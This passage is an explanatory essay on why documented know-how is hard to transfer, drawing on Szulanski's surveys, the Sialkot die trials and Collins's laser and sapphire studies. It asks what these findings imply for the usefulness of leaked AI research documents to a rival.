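# Why documented know-how is hard to transfer within firms, and what that implies for leaked AI methods

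## What it means for knowledge to be hard to transfer

In the study of organisations, knowledge transfer means moving a way of working from people who already use it to people who do not. Much of the research concerns transfers within a single company, where one plant or department has a better method and managers want another to adopt it. The unit that already uses the method is the *source*, the unit that is to copy it is the *recipient*, and the difficulty of the transfer is *internal stickiness*. The research also bears on the security of artificial intelligence (AI), because a competitor could steal written descriptions of an AI company's research methods, and their value depends on what the competitor can do with them.

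Large performance gaps persist between factories in the same company, even though there are few legal obstacles to copying and head office wants the better method in use everywhere. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, a study of how companies copy their own best practices, reported finding gaps of 2 to 1 "rather frequently" between otherwise comparable units, and gaps as wide as 10 to 1. Robert Camp, a benchmarking specialist at Xerox, told Szulanski that differences of 200 to 300 percent were typical when companies compared their own units. These figures come from the experience of people who make such comparisons for a living, and appear in a footnote without a sample or a definition of performance, so they show that large gaps occur but not how common they are.

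There are better statistics on a related question, how plants are managed. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed 35,000 manufacturing plants with the US Census Bureau in two waves, in 2010 and 2015. They found that 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Management practices accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending, information technology or workers' skills. Common ownership therefore does not make management uniform, though some of the differences within firms may be sensible, since plants that make different things may need different management.

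Firms that try to transfer know-how don't always succeed. Szulanski cites General Motors, which had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between divisions, and IBM, which had limited success passing redesigned logistics and hardware-design processes between business units. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, former Hewlett-Packard chief executive Lewis Platt said the company could improve its performance dramatically if it only knew what it knows. Managers usually blame rivalry between units or poor incentives. Szulanski, who surveyed 122 transfers, gave more weight to what the two sides knew and how well they could communicate.

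### Written and tacit knowledge

Economists had reasons to expect knowledge to be easy to transfer. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that sending information often costs very little, and that a buyer can then reproduce it at almost no cost. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) quotes Arrow's passage as typical of economic theory at the time and contrasts it with empirical studies of technical projects, in which the costs varied considerably.

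Arrow's account fits a chemical formula or a list of prices much better than it fits a working practice. Szulanski defines a practice as an organisation's routine use of knowledge. It lies partly in individual skills and partly in how people work together. Transferring a practice means rebuilding working relationships around different people, machines and materials.

Some of this can be written down, such as operating procedures, drawings, machine settings and computer code. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Von Hippel draws here on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that skilled people follow rules they do not know they are following. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they never empty their lungs completely when they breathe out, and most of them are unaware of it. Medical experts similarly follow rules they are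 unaware of when they make a diagnosis. Polanyi concluded that an art nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice, which is slow and expensive.

Unlike the swimmer's skill, which can't be captured in writing, some tacit knowledge is easy to write down, but nobody has thought to do it. Von Hippel repeats a scientist's account of why it is hard to copy a gravity-wave detector, an instrument that picks up faint disturbances in space. The crucial detail might be how the original builder glued on the sensors, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always rests a copy of the journal *Physical Review* on top of them for weight. A more careful author could have put that in the manual.

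The technician's journal also illustrates a separate difficulty, *causal ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which features of a practice produce its result, even among people who perform it well. Szulanski took the idea from the economists Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt, who had used it to explain why firms fail to match each other's efficiency. In the technician's case, the weight may matter a great deal, or any weight may do, or none may be needed. When a practice is causally ambiguous, people cannot list definitively what produced the result, even after the event. A source may therefore record every step faithfully and still be unable to tell the recipient which steps are safe to change.

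Whether a document is sufficient also depends on who reads it. *Absorptive capacity*, a term from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, is a recipient's ability to recognise, take in and apply new knowledge. They argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to learn from outside depends largely on the related knowledge it already has, down to basic skills and a shared vocabulary. Von Hippel gives the example of artists who want to make pictures with fractals, the endlessly detailed shapes of a branch of mathematics. A mathematician could start at once with a program written for mathematicians, but the same program would not help most of the artists, even though nothing is missing from it. The economist Richard Nelson observed that general technical knowledge costs relatively little to pass between professionals in one field, because they already share a systematic way of describing it.

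### Measuring the difficulty

The oldest measure used here is monetary cost. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the difficulty of a transfer by the value of the resources needed to complete it successfully. In 26 projects that moved manufacturing technology from plants in one country to plants in another, transfer costs ranged from 2 percent to 59 percent of total project costs and averaged 19 percent.

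According to von Hippel's summary, Teece counted the costs of transmitting and absorbing methods of organisation and operation, quality control, manufacturing procedures and similar know-how, but not the knowledge embodied in machinery, blueprints and technical specifications. On a $50 million project, the average figure would mean about $9.5 million spent on know-how beyond what the equipment and drawings contained. Von Hippel also places the study among those in which both sides cooperated fully. The average deserves some caution because it covers only 26 projects and the range is enormous, with transfer costing almost nothing at the low end. It also leaves out attempts that firms abandoned, since the measure is defined by successful transfer.

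Von Hippel also used cost as the measure, but applied it to a single unit of information. He defined the unit's stickiness as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular seeker can use. The same instruction can therefore be sticky for one reader and not for another. Stickiness rises if the reader lacks the right tools or background, or if the owner charges for access. Von Hippel deliberately made the definition broad so that he could study the effects of stickiness whatever its cause. Tacit knowledge is only one cause. Another is the volume of information needed. To prevent every fault in service, the designers of a new aeroplane would need a vast amount of information about how and where airlines will fly it. Much of this would be simple to write down, but the designers could not know in advance which items would matter.

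Szulanski doubted that cost was a good guide to how hard a transfer is. To find the *extra* cost of a difficult transfer, a company must know what the same transfer would have cost without the difficulty, and companies almost never have that figure. Two very different problems can also cost the same. One transfer might go over budget because the recipient needed another week of ordinary training, while another goes over by the same amount because a production line kept stopping and senior managers had to step in to find out why. The accounts would show the same overrun for both, though anyone involved would call the second transfer harder.

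Szulanski's alternative is *eventfulness*, the extent to which a transfer causes notable problems, especially ones that people have to solve by improvising rather than by routine. Its advantage is a natural zero, since nothing much happens in a transfer without difficulty. To measure it, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party, asking about missed dates, overspent budgets and unmet expectations, and about problems typical of each stage of a transfer.

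The drawback of measuring stickiness by eventfulness is that eventfulness depends on how well prepared the company is. Szulanski accepts this, and argues that people react to the difficulty they perceive rather than to an objective quantity. But it means that a low stickiness score is not evidence that a transfer cost little, because a firm with good routines for copying its own practices can have uneventful transfers that are still very expensive. Intel's Copy Exactly method, under which a new factory duplicates an existing one in fine detail, is one such routine.

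### The four stages of a transfer

Szulanski (2000), in *The Process of Knowledge Transfer*, criticizes most models for treating a transfer inside a firm as a single, costless, instantaneous act and any difficulty as an anomaly. Szulanski treats it as a process with four stages, each with its own difficulties. To see how the stages fit together, suppose a company owns two industrial bakeries with the same ovens and flour. The northern bakery throws away 2 loaves in every 100, and the southern bakery throws away 8.

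**Initiation** covers everything up to the decision to transfer. The company has both a need and the means to meet it before anyone notices either. Once an accountant compares the two bakeries' figures, someone has to find out why the northern one does better. Its manager credits a longer rising time for the dough, while the night shift thinks it is the way they load the ovens. Both may be right, and this uncertainty about what produces the better results is called causal ambiguity. The company must also work out whether the southern bakery has the space and staff for the northern method. Teece found in earlier work on technology transfer that such inquiries often take months.

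**Implementation** runs from the decision to the first day of use. The northern bakers write a manual and receive visitors from the south, and together they adapt the method to the southern bakery's range of loaves. The problems at this stage are mostly about communication. The southern bakery may be too busy to release people for training, or its staff may not know what to ask or may drop a step that looked pointless. Szulanski's questionnaire covers all of these, as well as the discovery that the source understands its own practice less well than expected. A baker who has handled similar dough for years can follow an instruction to let it rise "until ready", but a newcomer lacks the absorptive capacity to use it.

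**Ramp-up** is the period between first use of the transferred practice and satisfactory performance. On the first Monday, the southern bakery's waste may well rise from 8 loaves in 100 to 11. The air is damper than in the north, so the dough behaves differently. An operator whom the northern bakers trained takes another job, and the replacement has to learn while the line is running. A visiting oven specialist can fix the ovens but doesn't understand the whole process. The manual covers none of this because nobody in the north had encountered these problems. Szulanski describes ramp-up as a fairly brief opportunity to fix them.

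**Integration** begins once results are satisfactory, say at 3 wasted loaves in 100, and lasts until the new method becomes habit. New employees learn it as the way the bakery makes bread. Trouble at this stage is easy to miss. A temporary fix from the first month can become permanent, or the staff may drift back to the old method during a busy December. A company that stopped counting wasted loaves when ramp-up ended would still record the transfer as a success.

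The timing of help across these stages seems to matter too. *Overcoming Stickiness* (2016), a later study of 116 transfers in eight companies, found that giving source and recipient more opportunity to exchange tacit knowledge early on reduced difficulty when causal ambiguity was high, but increased it when the two sides had an *arduous relationship*, meaning distant or laborious communication. For the bakeries, this suggests bringing the southern bakers north at the start if nobody can explain the northern results, but being wary of doing so if the two sites struggle to communicate.

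### From chip factories to leaked documents

Chipmakers have a measure much like the bakery's count of good loaves. A *fab* is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, and *yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many of its chips work. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $40 at a yield of 50 percent and $25 at 80 percent. A company that copies a process from one fab to another can therefore judge the copy largely by its yield, and track ramp-up by how the yield rises. Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have both had to make such copies.

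AI companies also have know-how that others would like to copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, as distinct from the trained models themselves. These insights are found in code, documents and messages, and in researchers' heads. Here, a *leak* means that a rival obtains written material without the source's consent or help. The rival can read the material but cannot visit the source or ask its staff questions.

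That comparison may understate the rival's position, because a competing laboratory may know far more about the subject than a struggling sister factory does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe algorithmic insights as often compact and easy to transfer, and some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They warn that theft could save an adversary years of work. Scholars of organisations call knowledge "sticky" in some discussions and "leaky" in others. According to *Knowledge and Organization*, an essay on knowledge and working practice, they generally discuss the two separately, and the work on stickiness concentrates on movement inside firms. A leaked AI document involves both. If transfers struggle even when the practice is documented and both sides are willing, the question is whether a rival with only the documents struggles more, and by enough to matter.

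## How transfers stall when both sides are willing

Szulanski's 1996 survey is the best-known evidence that transfers can go wrong even when both sides are willing. Managers who blamed failed transfers on a lack of motivation often pointed to "not invented here" syndrome, a dislike of ideas from outside the unit. The business strategy scholar Michael Porter had supported this explanation in 1985, writing that recipients would rarely look for know-how elsewhere in the firm. He thought sources also had little reason to offer it, especially if doing so took up their best people's time.

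Szulanski instead attributes the trouble mostly to what the two sides know. If a company's units lack motivation, it can change how it pays and promotes people, but if they lack knowledge, it has to train them. The distinction also matters for leaks, because a competitor that steals a document presumably wants to use it. If motivation is the main obstacle inside firms, the competitor doesn't face it.

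### The companies and their practices

More than 60 companies expressed interest in the survey, and eight took part in full, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Szulanski wanted companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices, were already trying to do so and treated it as a priority. Each company then chose transfers of important activities between comparable units. It had to exclude activities one person could do alone and favour transfers that had shown signs of difficulty.

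This produced 38 practices, some technical and some administrative. Szulanski promised the companies confidentiality, so the full list is secret, but his examples include software development procedures, standards for technical drawings, and upward appraisal, in which staff assess their managers. Many practices went to more than one unit, making 122 transfers in total. The 271 completed questionnaires came from 110 people in source units, 101 in recipient units and 60 third parties.

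For most questions, people marked their response to a statement on a five-point scale from "Yes!" to "No!". One statement was that the recipient knew what questions to ask the source. Szulanski used the answers to build five measures of difficulty (one for each stage of a transfer and one for its overall outcome) and nine measures of possible barriers.

### How the barriers compared

An ordinary correlation compares two lists of numbers, such as the height and weight of every child in a class. It is 0 if they have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they rise together in an exact straight line. Szulanski had nine barriers and five measures of difficulty, so he used *canonical correlation*, which reduces each set to a single total. Each barrier's score is multiplied by a number, called a weight, and the results are added up. The same is done for the measures of difficulty. A computer finds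 the weights that make the two totals correlate as strongly as possible.

On average, the nine barriers accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the five measures of difficulty. The correlation between the two totals was 0.87, which is very high for a survey of this kind and means that they share about 75 percent of their variation. That share overstates how well the barriers explain the difficulties people reported, because the method builds the totals to match each other.

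The weights show how much each barrier contributed to its total:

| Barrier | What the questions covered | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Skills, common language, clear roles, technical and managerial competence | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Whether people know why the practice works; whether manuals exist and are accurate | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | Ease of communication; whether each side seeks or avoids collaboration | 0.33 |
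| Recipient lacks motivation | Whether the recipient saw benefit in 14 tasks, such as planning the transfer | 0.18 |
| Barren organisational context | Whether the company makes it easy to compare units, visit them and admit problems | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | Whether there was solid proof that the practice helped | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | Whether the source's good results were visible and stable | 0.09 |
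| Source lacks motivation | Whether the source saw benefit in 13 tasks, such as lending skilled staff | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Whether the recipient retrains staff and corrects problems quickly | −0.25 |

Szulanski put all the measures on a common scale, so their weights can be compared. If the recipient's absorptive capacity is one standard deviation (a typical-sized gap) worse than average and everything else about the transfer is average, the barrier total rises by 0.53. An equally large shortfall in the source's motivation raises it by only 0.05, less than a tenth as much.

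The negative weight at the bottom of the table was a surprise because it means that, after accounting for the other barriers, recipients with weaker systems for keeping a practice going had somewhat *less* trouble. Szulanski suggests that stronger systems were still holding the old practice in place. All the reports came four to eight months after the recipient first used the new practice, when staff would still have been unlearning the old one.

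Szulanski interprets the top three barriers as all concerning knowledge. He includes the relationship between units because the recipient relies on it to get knowledge when it needs it. He concluded that incentives alone were an inadequate remedy, and that companies would do better to build up their units' ability to learn, bring the units closer together and work out how their practices function.

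### How far to trust the ranking

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, mostly because many people had skipped the questions on dates, costs and satisfaction. That is a small sample for fitting weights to 14 measures. Canonical correlation uses the weights that make the correlation as high as possible, so it finds some relationship even in random numbers, typically around 0.5 with 14 measures and 87 questionnaires. The result of 0.87 is far above that, so chance is not a good explanation for it.

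The individual weights are less reliable. Szulanski repeated the analysis without the questions that people had skipped, which raised the number of usable questionnaires to 142. The correlation fell to 0.84 and the top three barriers kept their order, but the smaller weights changed. Szulanski accepts that the sample may be too small to determine any weights except the largest three, and the method doesn't test whether each weight is statistically significant. The weights of 0.18 for the recipient's motivation and 0.05 for the source's therefore don't establish that the recipient's matters more.

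Hindsight may also have biased the answers, because each person rated both the barriers and the difficulty of the transfer, months after it began. Someone who remembers a difficult transfer may decide that the recipient was incompetent, which would produce a correlation even if competence had made no difference. Szulanski consulted people on both sides and a third party, which guards against one-sided accounts but doesn't stop each person's memory of the outcome from affecting their account of its causes.

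Some of the questions about difficulty also overlap with the questions about its causes. One sign of difficulty at the initiation stage was that the source could not easily explain how it got its results, which is very close to the definition of causal ambiguity. Signs during implementation included a recipient that did not know what to ask or could not recognise its own requirements, which also indicates weak absorptive capacity. Another sign of difficulty, a source that was reluctant to share crucial knowledge, overlaps with motivation. But more of the overlap favours the two knowledge barriers, so part of their lead may come from how the questionnaire was written.

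The choice of companies in Szulanski's study probably lowered the estimated weight of motivation. If a bakery chain surveyed only the branches that volunteered to copy its best baking method, all of them would be keen, so keenness couldn't explain why some did better than others. Its estimated weight would be near zero, even if a reluctant branch would have failed completely. Head offices at Szulanski's companies were similarly keen on transfers, but individual units could still have been reluctant, so the sample must have contained some variation in motivation.

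The data also exclude abandoned transfers, because Szulanski could not get hold of them. In every transfer included, the recipient had used the practice for several months. Much of the harm from unwillingness probably occurs before then, when a manager declines to take part or lets the project lapse. Because companies favoured difficult transfers when they made their lists, the survey can't show how often transfers between willing units go wrong. It is better evidence of how harder transfers differ from easier ones.

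Every source in the sample took part in a transfer, even if some did so grudgingly, and none was the victim of a theft. The small weight on the source's motivation therefore comes from comparing more and less enthusiastic helpers. It doesn't show how well a recipient of leaked methods would manage with no help from the source.

The third-ranked barrier, an arduous relationship, is also harder to classify than it looks. Szulanski measured it with three questions. One asked how easy communication was. The other two asked whether the source and the recipient sought out collaboration, accepted it, preferred to avoid it or took part only when they had no choice. A unit that collaborates only when it has no choice would ordinarily be called unwilling. If those two questions measure willingness, the barrier's weight of 0.33 is partly evidence for the managers' explanation. Absorptive capacity and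 causal ambiguity are still well ahead of the two measures labelled as motivation, but the gap between the two explanations is smaller than it appears in the table.

### Motivation at different stages

Szulanski returned to the question in 2000, in the paper that treated transfer as a process, and examined which barriers mattered at each stage. He expected factors affecting the *opportunity* for a transfer to matter most during initiation, and those affecting its *execution* to matter later. For example, if nobody trusts a bakery's figures, nobody will propose copying its method. The skills of the bakers who have to learn the method matter only once the work starts.

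Motivation mattered more in this analysis. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Szulanski found that motivation and the perceived reliability of the source were significant barriers in the first three stages, while absorptive capacity was the strongest predictor of difficulty during implementation. The 2000 paper, like the earlier one, draws on a survey of 122 transfers in eight firms, so it looks like a second analysis of the same data and should not count as independent confirmation. It does suggest that motivation had low weights in 1996 partly because that analysis combined all the stages.

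Szulanski found that a highly motivated recipient could make ramp-up worse by turning away outside help or making unnecessary changes out of pride in its new method. A bakery enthusiastic about a new recipe, for example, might send the visiting experts home after a week and start adjusting it. If enthusiasm makes it easier to begin a transfer but harder to get the new practice working properly, the two effects will partly cancel out in a single overall measure. Szulanski also concluded that transfers may have a natural pace. If a company hurries, it may not put all the changes in place, and if it goes too slowly, half-finished arrangements may become permanent.

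This complicates the usual advice to offer incentives. A bonus for adopting a practice by a certain date might well get a reluctant unit to start, but it could also encourage an eager unit to rush through ramp-up and leave problems unsolved.

### What the pooled studies add

Eight companies is a small sample, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, are useful here. *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units* (Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues, 2012) began with more than 600 studies of knowledge transfer in multinational companies (MNCs) and kept those with suitable figures on new know-how moving into a subsidiary from elsewhere in the same company. This left 31 data sets covering 10,432 cases.

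They then estimated how strongly four factors predicted whether the subsidiary used the know-how. With the other factors held constant, the coefficients were 0.31 for social ties between the units, 0.31 for a shared vision of the company's goals, 0.25 for trust and 0.23 for the subsidiary's existing absorptive capacity. Together, the four factors explained 30 percent of the variation in use.

Absorptive capacity clearly matters here too, but it no longer ranks first. The comparison with Szulanski's 1996 survey is loose, because Montazemi and colleagues measured the use of know-how, while Szulanski measured how difficult it was to transfer. A subsidiary can struggle badly with a new practice and still end up using it. Montazemi and colleagues also left causal ambiguity out of their model. Three of their four factors describe the relationship between the units, and they argue that a shared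 vision helps partly because it makes sources less reluctant to share. Like Szulanski's measure of arduous relationships, shared vision seems to combine how well the units know each other with how much they want to cooperate.

Montazemi and colleagues had hoped to test pay as well, but too few studies had measured it. The individual studies they cite disagree. One from 2000 found no significant effect from how subsidiary managers were paid. But one from 2008 found that sources shared more when their general manager's pay depended on the performance of the whole multinational, and another from the same year found that units took in more know-how when performance-related pay covered all their employees. Pay is missing from the pooled results for lack of data, so its absence is not evidence that motivation doesn't matter.

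Other reviews support parts of both explanations. *Meta-analytic comparison on the influencing factors of knowledge transfer* combined 69 studies from different cultural settings and found effects for ambiguous knowledge, trust and the strength of ties, which fits Szulanski's second and third barriers. *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability* (2025) reviewed 129 studies in international settings and combined the 28 that had enough data on knowledge transfer. It reported a significant association between transfer and absorptive capacity, but the effect could run in either direction, since units that receive a lot of know-how may become better at absorbing it.

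The evidence that motivation matters is clearest in research on individuals. *Motivation and knowledge sharing*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies with 14,023 participants, found that people shared more knowledge when they had external rewards for it, and that the link was stronger when they were motivated by the activity itself. This is compatible with Szulanski's results, because a transfer also requires that the recipients can use what is shared. A motivated engineer may spend a week explaining a process to colleagues who still can't use it because they lack the background to follow the explanation.

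### A useful tool that workers did not want

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. A randomised trial can give better evidence about causes, because researchers assign an incentive by lottery, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports two such trials among soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan.

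The researchers invented a better die, the metal tool workers use to cut a ball's panels from a sheet of material. The new design fitted more panels onto each sheet, which cut total costs by about 1 percent, according to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. The average profit margin was 8 percent, so a firm with sales of $100 would have costs of $92 and a profit of $8. Saving 1 percent of its costs would add 92 cents, or more than a tenth, to its profit.

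In the first trial, the researchers divided 132 firms at random into three groups. One group received a sample die, a blueprint, a 30-minute demonstration and an offer to trade in an old die for a new one. Another received the die's value in cash, and the third received nothing. A firm counted as an adopter if it made 1,000 balls with the die. After 15 months, only five firms had adopted it, even though those five made the savings the researchers had predicted.

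Interviews suggested that the way firms paid their workers discouraged them from using the new die. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the die slowed them down while they got used to it. A cutter who normally earned $150 a month would lose $15 if he cut 10% fewer pieces in the first month. Atkin and colleagues report that workers resisted in various ways, and that some told the owner the die didn't work.

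The second trial tested this explanation on 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. The researchers reminded every owner about the die. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained to the owner why workers might be resisting, and offered one worker at each affected stage of production about a month's wages if he showed the owner he could use the die competently. J-PAL's results cover 13 firms in each group. Five firms in the bonus group adopted the die within six months, and none in the other group did. If those five would have adopted it anyway, the chance of them all being assigned to the same group would have been about 4 percent.

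The experiment is small, but its design is much stronger than any survey's. It shows that a modest change in incentives can lead a firm to adopt a technique when it already has the tool and the instructions. The researchers doubt that the bonus simply covered the firms' switching costs, because it was too small relative to those costs to explain such a large response. The treated owners also heard an explanation of why workers might be holding back, so some of the effect may have come from that conversation rather than the money.

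The trial is consistent with Szulanski's findings because the two studies covered very different kinds of transfer. The die was simple enough to demonstrate in half an hour, so causal ambiguity and a lack of absorptive capacity were unlikely to be major barriers. Szulanski deliberately looked for complicated practices that needed many people, in companies keen to transfer them. The barrier found in each study was the kind its setting made most likely. The die also came from outside researchers, so there was no sister factory whose people might have resented sharing it.

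In Szulanski's survey, a motivation problem can look like a knowledge problem. An owner whose cutters had told him the die was useless would sincerely have reported that there was no solid proof it worked. The survey would have recorded this as unproven knowledge, with no information about the cutters' pay. Szulanski asked whether the recipient *unit* saw benefit in various parts of the transfer, which is hard to answer for a factory where the owner benefits and the workers lose. The managers who agreed to a transfer may be willing even when the people who have to carry it out are not.

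### What the survey can show about manuals

The 1996 survey did not compare written instructions with working examples, whatever later research on such examples may show. The way it measured causal ambiguity also makes it a poor test of what manuals can do. Even so, people often cite it as evidence that written instructions are not enough. *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer*, a promotional profile from Szulanski's business school, INSEAD, credits him with showing that no instruction book is as beneficial as seeing the best practice in action.

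Szulanski's appendix lists eight statements under causal ambiguity. Five are about understanding, such as whether people know why a given action leads to a given outcome, and whether there is a precise list of the skills and resources the practice requires. The other three are about documents. They ask whether operating procedures are available, whether useful manuals are available, and whether these describe precisely what people actually do. (The heading gives the number of items as six. If two of the eight were dropped from the final measure, at least one of the three on documents must have stayed in.)

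A practice with no manual therefore scored as more causally ambiguous than an otherwise identical practice with a good one. Szulanski's finding that causal ambiguity went with difficult transfers may partly reflect that poorly documented practices are harder to transfer. People tend to draw almost the opposite lesson from it.

The published figures don't show whether good documentation or a good understanding of the practice helped transfers. Suppose one factory has an accurate manual for a process that nobody understands, while another understands its process thoroughly but has never written it down. Both could get the same middling score for causal ambiguity, though a visitor relying only on documents would be far better off at the first. Such pairs were probably uncommon in the sample, because answers to the causal ambiguity questions tended to be correlated. This suggests that companies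 with good manuals also understood their practices relatively well, which makes it even harder to separate the two effects.

The 1996 survey gives reasonable grounds for thinking that recipients differ in how much they can do with the same material, since its questions on absorptive capacity covered skills, competence and a common language, and none mentioned manuals. It does not show that fully documented practices are as hard to transfer as others, because it did not compare well-documented practices with poorly documented ones that people understood equally well.

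The Sialkot trials come a little closer to testing documentation, although that was not their purpose. The firms had a blueprint and a short demonstration, and those that used the die got the promised savings. That was enough instruction for a simple technique, but because the firms also had the die, the trials cannot show how they would have managed with the blueprint alone.

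## Why complete documents still leave things out

A complicated practice usually comes with far more paperwork than the Sialkot die. Even if its authors hold nothing back, a recipient can follow every page and still get poor results, for any of four reasons:

- The authors don't know which features of the practice matter.
- They know, but the point seems too obvious to write down.
- The manual covers the official practice, while the staff do something different.
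- The new site differs from the old one in a way that nobody thought to record.

### Thread, vacuum and grease

An attempt to copy a Russian physics experiment ran into all four. The sociologist Harry Collins followed a group at Glasgow University that wanted to repeat a measurement of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, or Q. The more slowly vibrations in the crystal die away, the higher its Q. Collins (2000) writes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

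The experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate and watch the vibration fade. Friction at the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the reading falsely low. The Moscow team had published a book that covered the method, including the film of pork fat needed between thread and crystal. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group still could not get a high reading. It took them another week with Chekhov, in June 1999, to get a reading above 100 million.

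The Russians themselves only partly understood some of what the Glasgow group lacked. They had found by trial and error that fine Chinese silk gave better readings than other silks, and Collins classes the choice of thread partly as something whose importance neither side had yet recognised. An author in that position can name the right thread without being able to say which of its properties matters.

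The length of the thread probably didn't seem worth mentioning. Chekhov used the shortest thread possible, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group used longer threads. A diagram in the Moscow book showed a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch.

The vacuum illustrates the gap between official and actual practice, because a published report would be unlikely to mention the vacuum used in trial runs. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. Chekhov halved that time, accepted a much poorer vacuum in the trial runs and saved the best one for the final measurement. This let him make many more attempts, and the experiment depended on many attempts.

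Chekhov's second way of greasing the thread was to run it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow scientists copied him, they found that some people's skin produced reliable grease, some people's worked only occasionally, and some people's was too dry to work at all. They began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. Even an accurate instruction from Moscow could therefore have failed in Glasgow because a different person carried it out.

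Documents leave things out for several reasons, which have different remedies. A good interviewer can get an author to supply details that seemed too obvious to write down, and an observer can correct an official manual by watching a shift at work. Differences between sites are harder to address, since the manual's author may never have seen the new site. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) distinguishes firms that fail to copy a practice from firms that copy it successfully but don't benefit. Differences between sites can produce the second outcome. Interviewing a manual's author also won't help if the author doesn't know what matters.

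### An industry in which nobody can copy

This ignorance is called causal ambiguity, and it had the second-largest weight among the barriers in Szulanski's survey. *Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) presents a model in which causal ambiguity alone can produce lasting differences in profit between firms, even if every firm is too small to influence prices.

In *Why Do Firms Differ?*, Klein (2012) quotes the strategy scholar Peter Zemsky's summary of the model. A large number of firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter an industry. Each entrant then draws its costs at random from a known distribution. Firms that draw high costs leave, and those that remain earn unusually high returns on average.

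Suppose it costs $10 million to enter a market. One entrant in five turns out to have low costs and earns $50 million, while the other four earn nothing. On average, entrants only get back the $10 million they paid, so outsiders have no reason to enter. Yet every firm still in business is $40 million ahead, and anyone who looked only at those firms would wonder why nobody had copied them.

The model assumes that firms cannot learn from each other's success and derives what follows, but it doesn't test that assumption. Each draw is independent, so the tenth entrant gains nothing from the experience of the first nine. The same assumption makes a stolen manual useless in the modeled industry.

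Reed and DeFillippi point out in *Causal ambiguity* that Lippman and Rumelt also did not identify where the ambiguity comes from. Lippman and Rumelt's argument covered ambiguity inside firms as well as between them, so a successful firm might be unable to repeat its own success at a second plant. *Determinants of Causal Ambiguity and Difficulty of Knowledge Transfer within the Firm* (2013) proposes four origins for ambiguity inside a firm: how complex the knowledge is, how tacit, how local, and how relevant to what people there already know. The paper offers a framework but does not test how much each origin contributes.

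### The laser that nobody built from print

The classic evidence that written instructions can fail comes from a much earlier study by Collins. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts that Collins was looking for a thesis subject in 1970 when he came across a group at the University of Essex trying to copy a new type of laser.

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser was designed to get more power out of a gas laser by raising the pressure of the gas. Many laboratories had been trying to do this, but at higher pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser in pulses too short for an arc to form. It had a working laser in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone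 who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) saw an advantage in studying the TEA laser because it either works or doesn't, which made success easy to recognise. In the summer of 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

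Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. In four of the 12 links through which laboratories got the information they used, someone went to work at the source for a time.

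Knowing all the details of the laser was not enough to teach someone else to build it. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run, had no idea why, and gave up.

Contact with a successful laboratory often failed as well, at least at first, because the scientists there did not understand their own device. One scientist had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. In another case, whether a laser worked depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed it only because of previous experience with such lasers.

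Sources could also make the opposite mistake and overstate a requirement. One supplied correct equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes but did not know how accurately the metal had to match them, and gave the impression that the match had to be very close. A British laboratory tried to meet this standard and found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

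### How far the laser case generalises

Several features of Collins's case made documents look less effective than they might be elsewhere, so it does not show that documents cannot transfer a skill.

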